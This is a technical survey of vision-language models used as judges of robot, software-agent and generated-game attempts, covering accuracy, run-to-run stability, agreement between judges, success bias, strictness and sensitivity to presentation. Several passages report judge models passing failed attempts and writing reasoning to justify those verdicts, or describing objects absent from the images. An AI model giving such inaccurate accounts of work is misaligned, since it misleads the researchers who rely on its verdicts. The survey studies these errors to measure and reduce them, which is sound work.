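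Two of Chen's tasks, putting a ring on a peg and unclipping a cable, involve the kind of contact that the older judges assessed poorly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged 77 of these 80 attempts correctly (96.25%), so the newer models can judge some contact-dependent tasks well. This doesn't show that they would score far above 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, because a ring on a peg is probably easier to see than a part on an assembly board.

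On other labs and robots, the newer models fall to between 74% and 79%. The cutoff seems to be part of the problem. All four models have an AUROC between 0.861 and 0.869, so they are about equally good at ranking successes above failures, but the two Claude models lose several more points than the other two when a cutoff of 0.5 converts their probabilities into verdicts. Tuning the cutoff on a few labelled attempts from the new lab might recover some of that loss.

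These attempts and the RoboMeter attempts in *FailBench* appear to come from the same collection. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on the *FailBench* attempts, higher than any of the newer models scored on these. But it received video instead of four frames, and Navasardyan and colleagues had removed the partly completed attempts and reviewed the labels. Because of these differences, the results can't show which model is better, but they do suggest how much the choice of frames and attempts can affect scores.

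The high scores on community videos need a similar caution, because they leave out the 65 videos whose outcome was unclear.

*MotorMind* (September 2026), a study of VLMs that control robots, tested how well models judge individual actions and steps rather than whole tasks. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate model tested. It correctly judged whether an action had brought the robot closer to its goal 76.25% of the time, and whether the robot had completed the current step 82.50% of the time. It took 8.7 seconds per query, compared with 0.3 seconds for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which matters if a robot has to wait for the answer before moving on.

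The largest test of the newer models, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), ran 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators went through each video frame by frame and marked every point where the robot completed part of the task or lost progress. The comparison between judges and annotators therefore covers both the robot's progress during each attempt and the final result.

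To assess judgments of the final result, Liang and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of attempts at the same task with the ranking from the labels. Kendall's tau was 0.695 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.646 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.601 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best specialised judge, Flora-Rewarder-27B, scored 0.572, so the strongest general-purpose models led, as they did in *FailBench*. This version of tau gives no credit for ties, so even a perfect judge would score below 1 if some attempts ended equally complete. When asked for the most complete attempt at a task, GPT-6.1 Sol picked it at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would succeed less than half the time.

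The judges were much worse at detecting setbacks, when the robot lost progress on its task. Given a video's frames in order, GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 24% of setbacks, though about three quarters of those it reported were real. Given two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of its reports were correct. It was especially hard to detect that an object had been placed in the wrong spot, because the motion looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction.

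A judge can miss most of these setbacks and still be useful for sorting finished attempts. RoboReward-4B responded to the fewest setbacks of any specialised judge, yet the top tenth of attempts by its final scores contained about twice the usual share of full successes. That may be enough for a lab that only wants to pick out good recordings, but not for a robot that has to notice a setback, such as a cup falling off the shelf, while it is still working.

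## Whether repeated runs and different judges agree

Repeating an evaluation rarely gives exactly the same score. The agent may grasp a cup on one attempt and drop it on the next. The judge may also give a different answer for the same images, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Switching to another judge model or rewording the prompt between runs can also change the score.

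### Separating the agent's variation from the judge's

To measure how much a judge's scores vary between runs, researchers have it grade the same saved evidence several times, with the same frames, instruction, prompt, rubric and model version. Some judges, such as the GPT-4o grader in *MCU*, write their own criteria. Researchers who repeat the grading with such a judge have to decide whether to reuse the first set of criteria, because new criteria can change the scores even if the model applies them consistently.

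Running the agent again and grading the new attempts measures the agent's variation and the judge's together. If the two are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}} = \sigma^2_{\text{agent}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

Suppose a success rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across complete reruns, and 0.7 points when the judge regrades one saved set. The agent then contributes a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.5^2 - 0.7^2} = 2.4$ points, so a more consistent judge would barely reduce the total variation. With real robots, the agent's contribution is often large because researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 trials, according to Navasardyan and colleagues. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 25 trials would have a standard deviation of 10 points, even with a perfect judge.

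Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, measured all three kinds of variation for software agents that use images and tools to complete tasks in simulated apps. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, the standard deviation was below 1.3% both when Claude regraded the same attempts and when the agents repeated the tasks. Two judges from other companies ranked the agents almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.95 to 0.99.

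### Ten gradings of the same games

In *GameCraft-Bench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete video games. Each agent also submitted a record of keyboard and mouse input that demonstrated its game. Software replayed the input and took two frames per second from the resulting video, and GPT-5.5 scored the frames against a rubric. To test the judge's stability, Luo and colleagues saved all the evidence for two types of game and ran GPT-5.5 on it ten times. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, in points out of 100.

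| Agent that built the games | Card games | Simulation games |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

These figures appear to be averages over all games of a type, and the benchmark has five card games and six simulation games. If the variation is independent from game to game, a single game's score has a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.1 points. Individual rubric items could vary more, since each game's score combines many of them. Luo and colleagues attribute the remaining variation mainly to borderline cases, such as whether the effect of playing a card is clear enough on screen.

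Over all 140 games, variation of this size would change an agent's average score by about 0.1 points. The top two agents scored 41.46 and 39.49, so randomness in the judge's scoring is very unlikely to explain their order. The test doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the agents built the games again.

In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have agents write programs that simulate physical events, such as a cube falling into water. GPT-5.6 Sol grades each simulation five times, each time looking at 20 frames and scoring four criteria from 0 to 1. The final score uses the averages. For one simulation of the falling cube, the averages ranged from 0.772 for continuous, coherent motion to 0.978 for the cube visibly entering the water. Jiang and colleagues call the spread between the five runs generally small, but they plot it without stating figures, so their result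 is harder to use than the one from *GameCraft-Bench*.

In both studies, the judges grade things that coding agents made, a game in one and a physics simulation in the other, rather than an embodied agent's performance. The frames are clean computer renderings. Robot footage often has blocked views and tiny points of contact, which could produce more borderline cases and less stable verdicts.

Navasardyan and colleagues' results allow a rougher check on robot recordings. They ran two of their judges twice on the same attempts, first with recommended settings where these were available, then with settings that made the output as predictable as possible. The table shows balanced accuracy or, for REFLECT, the share of failures recognised.

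| Dataset | Gemini 3 Flash, first run | Second run | Gemma-4-31B-it, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 13 datasets | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| RoboArena | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| UR5-Fail | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| REFLECT | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of REFLECT's 30 failures in the first run and 17 in the second, so at least five verdicts changed. On RoboArena's 100 attempts, Gemma gave 70 correct verdicts in the first run and 80 in the second. The settings differed between runs, so these changes can't be attributed to chance alone. Gemini's score on each dataset changed by an average of 2.4 points, but the increases and decreases largely cancelled, so its mean over the 13 datasets changed by less than one point.

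### Why a stable average can hide unstable verdicts

The same cancellation happens between individual verdicts. Suppose a judge grades 200 rollouts. It always gives the same answer on 160 of them, but the other 40 are borderline and it calls each a success half the time. Two gradings will then disagree on about 20 rollouts, or 10% of the total. Yet the standard deviation of the success rate is only

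$$\frac{\sqrt{40 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{200} = 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points. A researcher who reports only the success rate can live with that. It is a bigger problem for an agent that retries or moves on depending on each verdict, like the one in *VoyagerVision*, because one verdict in ten may depend on luck.

Studies of text judges, which compare written answers instead of pictures, have measured how often repeated runs agree. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times, at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about 32% of the time, or 6.4% averaged over all 50 prompts. The overall winner was the same in every run.

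Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated each comparison 50 times, using two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. There were 29 questions, each with two good answers chosen to be close in quality. The measure of instability is the flip rate, the share of runs that go against the judge's own most common verdict:

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

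Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the runs that ended in each verdict, and $N$ is the total number of runs. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but few questions were close to that. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. One question reached 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible only because the judges could also answer with a tie.

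A flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. With two possible verdicts, a flip rate of 20% means that two runs disagree $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of the time. The ten unstable prompts in *Pinned and Still Unstable* are therefore comparable to a flip rate of about 20%.

At temperature zero, the rate at which verdicts flipped between runs fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Some of these flips aren't random, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs and a judge may prefer whichever comes first. The answers were also chosen to be closely matched, which makes the judges look less stable than they would on easy cases. The percentages may not apply to newer models or to video. However, the pattern of many steady verdicts and a few very unstable ones is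 likely to matter for judging robots too, since their attempts also include clear successes and near misses.

### How many votes a verdict needs

Taking the majority of several runs makes a verdict more stable. If each run independently gives the judge's usual verdict with probability $1-f$, the chance that a majority of $K$ runs gives it is

$$P_K = \sum_{i=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{i}(1-f)^i f^{K-i}$$

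for an odd $K$ and two possible verdicts. The table shows the result for three flip rates.

| Flip rate $f$ | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps least when the judge's verdict varies most between runs. If a judge gives its less common verdict on 40% of runs, a majority vote over eleven runs still has a one-in-four chance of returning that verdict.

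Yagubyan found the same thing by drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. It took about three runs to reach 90% agreement and eleven to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 weren't enough for 95%. A lab could save money by running the judge three times on every attempt and adding more runs only where the first three disagree.

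Scores also vary between repeated runs, as verdicts do. When the same two judges scored each answer separately out of ten, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single pair of scores would often put the answers in the wrong order.

All these percentages measure how well a few runs predict the judge's own long-run answer. None of them measures whether that answer is right.

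### When another model does the judging

Two judges can each be very consistent and still disagree with each other. Ma and colleagues had four models judge the same 100 attempts by software agents, which three experts had already labelled. The models saw the agents' actions and the results as well as the images. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Attempts passed | False positives | False negatives | Agreement with the human majority |
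|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 44 | – | – | – |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 34 | 2 | 12 | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 51 | 10 | 3 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 46 | 9 | 7 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 2 | 18 | 80% |

The success rate ranges from 28% to 51% depending on the judge. This 23-point range is much larger than the standard deviation from regrading with the same judge, which is less than 1.3%. GPT-5.4 and Qwen must disagree on at least 23 attempts, although each matches people on 80 or more. The choice of judge seems to greatly affect how capable the agents look but have little effect on which agent comes first, since different judges ranked the agents almost identically on the full benchmark. Rewording a prompt can have a similar effect to changing the judge. In Yagubyan's text study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

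*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared three open VLMs as judges of the robot policy OpenVLA. The policy ran inside video models, which generate footage of what would happen after each action, so no real robot moved. Each judge saw 16 frames, with extra ones from the second half of the rollout. The closest pair, InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3.6-27B, reached moderate agreement by Cohen's kappa. Agreement was high on the simplest tasks and lower on tasks involving fine positioning, contact, soft objects or stacking.

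Nilaksh and colleagues kept the two judges that agreed most and counted a rollout as a success only if both passed it. This guards against one judge's leniency, but it also rejects more real successes. If each judge had recall and specificity of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the pair would have a specificity of 0.96 but a recall of 0.64. Choosing judges because they agree with each other is also risky, because they may agree by making the same mistakes.

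Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 judges and measured how much each pair's errors overlapped. They divided the number of attempts that both judges got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong, so the overlap is 1 if two judges make exactly the same errors and 0 if they share none. The highest overlap, 0.82, was between RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, two specialised detectors that label almost every attempt a failure. These two agree largely because their verdicts depend little on the video.

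The mean overlap across all 78 pairs was 0.28, which sounds as though the judges mostly make different mistakes and could correct one another. But two judges that err independently on a share $e$ of attempts would have an overlap of

$$\frac{e^2}{2e - e^2} = \frac{e}{2-e}$$

which is only 0.14 when each is wrong a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma, which are both wrong about that often, have an overlap of 0.27. When one of them is wrong, the other is wrong about 43% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors were independent.

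Voting gained little, partly because the judges seem to share some of their errors. If three judges were each right 76% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 85% of the time. The actual vote of the three strongest judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On the assembly recordings, the vote scored 0.55, while Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.60. All three judges seem to have been wrong on 134 of the 2,197 attempts, which voting can't correct. Independent errors would produce about a third as many. Dai and colleagues found a similarly small gain from a three-judge vote on household tasks.

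A lab could still use disagreement between judges to choose which attempts a person should review. The reviewer would catch many of the errors that only one judge makes, but errors that all the judges share would go unreviewed.

### Repeatability is not accuracy

Suppose a judge scores Minecraft houses out of ten. Its scores for the same house have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and on average they are one point higher than people's. If $b$ is this constant leniency and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one run, the typical error of an average over $K$ independent runs is

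$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}}$$

| Runs averaged | Random spread | Constant leniency | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging five runs cuts the random spread in the judge's scores by more than half but reduces the typical error by only about 8%. Averaging 100 runs would remove almost all of the spread, but the score would still be a point too high.

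GPT-5.5, the stable judge in *GameCraft-Bench*, seems to make this kind of error. Luo and colleagues had people score some of Kimi-K2.6's games from the same replays. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

| Type of game | People | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card games | 18.8 | 18.5 | −0.3 |
| Idle games, which largely play themselves | 32.9 | 41.7 | +8.8 |
| Racing games | 17.4 | 19.8 | +2.4 |
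| All | 22.7 | 26.0 | +3.3 |

The gap on idle games is 17 times the largest standard deviation in the repeated runs, so random variation in the judge is very unlikely to explain it. The close match on card games comes partly from errors that cancel out. GPT-5.5 scored visual clarity 6.1 points lower than people did, but gave higher scores for game mechanics and the amount of content. The overall averages come from just 13 games, so the exact size of the leniency is uncertain, and Luo and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary.

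In a larger comparison by Jiang and colleagues, experts scored 231 simulations from the same frames and criteria as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Pearson correlation between the experts and the judge was 0.73. On the 40 simulations that more than one expert scored, the correlation between experts was 0.62. This difference doesn't show that the judge was better than a person, because with 40 cases the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between experts runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. The judge also had an advantage because its scores were averages of five runs.

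The Pearson correlation is evidence that the judge can tell better simulations from worse ones, which repeated runs alone can't provide. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as agreement in absolute values, but it would be the same if the judge scored every simulation too high by the same amount.

Repeated runs also can't supply evidence that the frames lack. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a *WorldSolver* simulation of colliding billiard balls a visual grade of 99.5 out of 100. The numerical check gave it 73.7, because the change in the balls' total momentum didn't match the recorded outside forces. That mismatch is hard to see in a video, so grading the same 20 frames another hundred times would probably have produced the same near-perfect score.

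## Systematic errors of judge models

Detecting a judge's systematic errors requires comparing its verdicts with a trusted reference, such as human labels or a simulator's record. Researchers most often report that judges pass failed attempts, but some judges mostly reject successful ones, and some change their verdicts when only the layout of the images changes.

### Success bias

Success bias is a judge's tendency to call an attempt successful when the evidence is unclear. The most detailed measurements come from software agents, not robots. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, collected about 1,300 attempts at tasks on simulated websites and desktop computers and had models from 2024 and 2025 judge them, in 14 configurations. They call the error agreement bias. If $\hat{r}_i$ is 1 when the judge passes attempt $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 when the attempt really succeeded,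 then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{r}_i - r_i) = \frac{FP - FN}{n}$$

A judge's bias is the gap between its estimate of the success rate and the true rate. On the desktop tasks, the agent succeeded 22% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 28 points, so it would have estimated about 50%. All 14 configurations overestimated the success rate. Programmed checks served as the reference. Those for the web tasks first had to be repaired, and the repaired checks matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of attempts.

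When a judge model wrongly passes an attempt, the attempt typically looks like the right kind of activity but lacks a decisive step. In one case, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge passed the attempt and wrote reasoning to justify the verdict.

On the web tasks, the bias was worse when the judge had to choose strictly between success and failure. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could also answer "partial success", which counted as a failure, its specificity rose from 36% to 47% and its recall stayed at 90%. The bias was also worse when the judge was weaker than the agent. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash identified only 28% of the failures of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taking a majority of eight answers barely helped, because a single answer was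 right only about half the time on failed web attempts.

### Describing success before judging

Andrade and colleagues suspected that the models know what a good attempt looks like but don't use that knowledge once they have a finished attempt in front of them. Their remedy splits the work into two queries. In the first, the model receives the task $q$ and the initial screenshot $s_0$, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task. In the second, it receives the full attempt $\tau$ together with its own description $k$, and gives a verdict $v$:

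$$k \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, s_0), \qquad v \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, k)$$

Asking for the description $k$ and the verdict in separate queries matters because it keeps $k$ from depending on what the agent did. On the web tasks, specificity was 71% with two queries and 49% when one prompt asked for both, hardly better than the 47% without any description. The single prompt probably does worse because a model that already has the attempt tends to write a description that fits it.

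The table gives results for the web and desktop tasks combined.

| Judge | Recall, one step | Recall, two steps | Specificity, one step | Specificity, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 90% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 92% | 40% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% | 85% | 78% | 87% |

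Specificity rose much more than recall fell for every judge in the study, but better judges gained less specificity: nine points for GPT-5, compared with 25 for GPT-4.1 mini. The strongest models of late 2026, which the study predates, might gain even less.

Some of the lost recall reflects a difference in criteria rather than an error by the judge. If the first search result is the cheapest product, the programmed check passes an agent that bought it without comparing prices, while the two-step judge may reject the attempt for skipping the comparison. Whether that is too strict depends on whether the researcher cares about the result or the method.

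The extra query in two-step judging also raises token costs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a web agent's attempts and had it retry those it rejected, the system with the ordinary judge used 1.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone, and the system with the two-step judge used 2.2 times as many. Part of the difference between the two systems comes from the agent's additional work after the two-step judge's more frequent rejections.

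The study's only robot test is a small one in which a simulated arm had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and then hang a wrench on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the attempt every 20 time steps, and the policy replanned the arm's movements if the model judged it off track. In the two-step version, the model first predicted from the initial image how the scene should look at that moment, then compared its prediction with the current image.

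| Set-up | Completed at least the first step | Completed both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 34 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| With the ordinary judge | 39 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| With the two-step judge | 36 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

Andrade and colleagues attribute the ordinary judge's poor result to agreement bias, because the judge triggered hardly any additional replanning. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish this. With 50 rollouts per set-up, even the difference between 8 and 16 could plausibly be due to chance. The two prompts also define failure differently, and the results don't include recall or specificity for the judge itself. The evidence that judging in two steps reduces success bias is therefore weak for robots, though it is good for software agents.

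### What the error looks like in robot recordings

Navasardyan and colleagues manually reviewed robot attempts that the judges in their benchmark had misjudged. They focused on Gemma-4-31B-it because they could read its reasoning.

Gemma sometimes passed an attempt because the robot's movements matched the instruction, even though the state of the scene did not. For example, it judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It also passed attempts in which the goal was physically impossible, such as one where a bowl sat upside down for the whole recording and another where a knife lay across the opening.

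Other errors were false reports of what the images contained. In the clearest case, Gemma described an apple in an empty bowl while checking its own answer. In another, the grapes never left the table, but Gemma gave more weight to one misleading camera view than to two others.

Gemma often passed an attempt even when its reasoning included the right grounds for doubt. In a drawer task, the reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was inside the drawer or only at its opening, but left it unresolved. Its reasoning about a failed stacking task ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." This standard requires evidence of failure rather than evidence of success, so an attempt passes whenever the pictures are ambiguous.

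The inspection followed no fixed procedure and covered a small share of the errors, and Navasardyan and colleagues state that none of these observations has statistical support. They did measure the length of Gemma's reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Hard cases probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the difference doesn't mean that reasoning causes errors. But it is evidence against the idea that Gemma failed because it reasoned too little about the hard cases.

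### Judges that are too strict

In the examples from the inspection, Gemma passed failed attempts, but over the whole benchmark it seems to have rejected successful ones more often. The published figures on shared errors allow an estimate. Another judge, RoboFAC-7B, calls almost every attempt a failure, so nearly all of its errors are rejected successes. A judge that shares many of these errors must therefore reject many successes too.

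Let $x$ be the share of successes that a judge rejects and $y$ the share of failures that it passes. Its balanced accuracy is $1 - (x+y)/2$. The benchmark has 1,021 successes and 1,176 failures, and RoboFAC-7B's own score implies that it rejects about 980 of the successes. The overlap between the two judges' errors, measured as before, is then about

$$\frac{980x}{980 + 41x + 1176y}$$

Solving for $x$ and $y$ gives these approximate rates:

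| Judge | Overlap with RoboFAC-7B | Successes rejected | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.11 | 16% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 35% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.28 | 33% | 15% |

Gemini 3 Flash is clearly biased toward judging attempts successful, GPT-4o errs about equally in both directions, and Gemma is strict. Gemma may still pass most of the attempts it finds ambiguous, as the inspection of its reasoning suggests, and reject successes for other reasons. That inspection covered only a selection of false positives, so it could not show Gemma's overall bias.

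Other judges are also strict. GPT-5 passed only 38 of Wu and Gao's 100 robot clips, although 50 showed successes. The same model can be lenient on some tasks and strict on others. GPT-4.1 was lenient with the web and desktop attempts but strict with the simulated robot videos that Saurabh and colleagues used, where it misjudged successes more often than failures on all four tasks. The two studies used different prompts and different material, so either could have caused the reversal. A researcher therefore can't correct one study's results by subtracting the bias that another study found in the same model.

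### Evidence that is missing and evidence that goes unread

Some wrong verdicts are unavoidable because the judge never received the decisive information. Similarly, a robot's software often logs an attempt as a success based on its joint sensors, even if the part it was holding ended up in the wrong place. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tests how much of the information needed to correct such a log is in the joint data and how much is in a picture.

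The tests used a simulated two-armed robot called ALOHA and two tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts would fail, then kept 500 attempts per task that the robot's own check had passed. The simulator recorded 238 of these cube attempts and 159 of the peg attempts as failures. These shares are high because Bedi provoked the failures, so they don't show how often real robots report false successes.

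Bedi then trained two simple classifiers to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics about the speed of the arm joints. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels in the final camera image. The table gives results on 150 held-out attempts per task.

| Task | False successes found from joint data | Found from the image | True successes kept, joint data | Kept, image |
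|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a cube | 97% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% | 81% | 99% |

For the peg, the reported rates imply 48 false successes in the test set. The joint data revealed 31 of them and the image 45.

The joint-data results are probably too optimistic. In the cube task, the average joint speeds of real and false successes differed by as little as one part in a thousand, which a simulator without sensor noise can resolve but a real robot's sensors probably couldn't. In the peg task, the scripted controller steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's movements revealed how far the peg had shifted. Bedi therefore treats the joint-data figures as upper limits, which strengthens the case for using a camera.

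The image classifier was trained on labelled examples of one task and was not a VLM. The scene was simulated, and software could isolate the object by its colour. The classifier's success shows that the final image contained enough information to catch nearly all the false successes, but a general-purpose judge might not have used that information. The failures were also fairly easy to see, because the peg ended up away from the socket rather than a millimetre short of it.

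A judge can fail because the evidence is missing or because the model doesn't extract it. Giving the same model the facts in text helps separate the two causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, using MiniGrid, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds in which an agent moves between squares, opens doors and avoids hazards. They gave 98 matched pairs, each with one successful and one failed attempt, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model judged both attempts correctly in 46.9% of the pairs when it saw images, and in 76.5% when it read a description of the world's exact state. Much of its difficulty was therefore in reading the images, but even with the facts supplied, it misjudged at least one attempt in nearly a quarter of the pairs.

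No equivalent comparison seems to exist for robots. It would be most useful for assembly tasks, where judges perform close to chance and researchers don't know whether better cameras or better models would help more.

### Sensitivity to wording, frame order and rendering

A good judge's verdict should change when the outcome changes and stay the same when only the presentation does. Zhang and colleagues write the second half of this requirement as

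$$\hat{y} \perp \phi \mid s$$

which means that once the events $s$ are fixed, the verdict $\hat{y}$ should be independent of the presentation $\phi$. Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, tests both halves in MiniGrid, where the simulator supplies the correct answer.

It starts with a successful attempt by a planning program and creates up to two variants. The first hides some early evidence from the judge but leaves the outcome a success. In the second, a counterfactual, the researchers change one detail of the world and replay the same actions, which now fail. For example, if they locked a door, the agent would make the same moves but end up on the wrong side of it. The original and counterfactual recordings can look very similar, so a judge that only recognises the general pattern of a successful attempt will pass both.

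To test the effect of presentation, the researchers reword the question, alter the visual style, or reorder the frames, which are numbered so the judge can still work out the sequence. They also compare separate images with a storyboard that puts all the frames into one image. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted a successful attempt, and how often they both accepted it and rejected its counterfactual.

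| Judge | Successes accepted, storyboard | Separate images | Both verdicts right, storyboard | Separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4's results show why both halves of the requirement need testing. Its verdicts were identical in the two formats because it called nearly everything a failure, so their consistency was not the sign of reliability it would normally be. Qwen3-32B passed every successful attempt in the storyboard format but never got a whole pair right.

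The evidence for the changes between formats is weak, although they look large, especially for GPT-4o. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 18 successful attempts, so one verdict moves a figure by almost six points. Averaged over ten judges, the share of pairs judged correctly rose from 16.3% with storyboards to 33.7% with separate images, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.063$). The prompts and running conditions also differed, so the layout may not be the cause.

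The evidence on frame order and visual changes is even weaker. Some verdicts became wrong when the presentation changed, and others became right. Zhang and colleagues made 180 comparisons, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. *GridWM-Judge* (2026), a shorter account of an earlier version of the benchmark with 13 models, calls the verdicts "brittle" under such changes. The later statistics neither rule this out nor establish it for any particular model and change.

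The earlier account also reports a "fragility paradox", in which models that were better at predicting the next frame after an action did not give more stable verdicts, and sometimes gave less stable ones. One proposed explanation is that weaker models fall back on nearly the same answer however the task is presented. That fits GPT-5.4's perfect consistency, although GPT-5.4 is not a weak model. But the prediction test may not be a good measure of skill. The earlier version offered four choices, so guessing would score 25%, and the ten models in the later paper scored between 17.5% and 28.2%. If the later test also had four choices, most of the differences between models could be noise.

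The results on counterfactuals are firmer because Zhang and colleagues repeated that test on 432 pairs, this time giving the judge reference material. GPT-5.4 judged both attempts correctly in 32.2% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.8%, while random guessing would get both right in 25%. In a smaller run of the same test, GPT-5.4 accepted 75% of the successes and half of the failures. Without reference material, it had accepted only 6% of the successes and had looked far too strict.

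MiniGrid's coloured squares look very different from robot footage, and models may have had little training on them. Nobody seems to have run the same controlled checks on recordings of real robots or on Minecraft builds, where a reworded prompt or a different layout could matter more or less than in MiniGrid. The effect of layout would be easy to test, since changing it needs no new recordings or labels. Counterfactuals are harder to make for a physical robot because nobody can replay an attempt exactly with one detail changed.

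### The order of two candidates and a model's own work

Judges that choose between two candidates may also favour one position, such as the left, or favour outputs they produced themselves. *LEGO-Anything* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of both errors on visual material. Six OpenAI models rebuilt scenes from single pictures by writing code for the 3D program Blender, and the same six models then judged the results.

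The judge saw the original picture and two renderings from different stages of one model's work on it, then chose which rendering was closer in geometry and which was closer in appearance. Computed scores determined the correct answers. The geometry score measures how well the visible surfaces match in 3D, and the appearance score is the share of pixels with nearly the right colour. Each of the six models supplied 60 pairs from its own work, and all six judged every pair, which gives a six-by-six table of agreement rates. The table below summarizes these rates by comparing each model's judgments of its own scenes with the average of the other five judges.

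| Builder | Geometry, judged by itself | Judged by others | Appearance, judged by itself | Judged by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.7% | 53.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 45.0% | 45.7% | 78.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.3% | 47.7% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 43.7% | 48.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.3% | 41.0% | 65.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.0% | 41.3% | 38.3% | 43.7% |
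| Average | 45.8% | 45.4% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

Models were no better or worse at judging their own scenes than at judging other models' scenes. With 60 pairs, each self-judged figure has a standard error of about six points, so the gaps in individual rows mean little. Which model built the scene affected the results more than which model judged it. All six judges were better at judging the appearance of GPT-6 Astra's scenes than of GPT-5.6 Luna's, perhaps because Astra's revisions made clearer visual changes.

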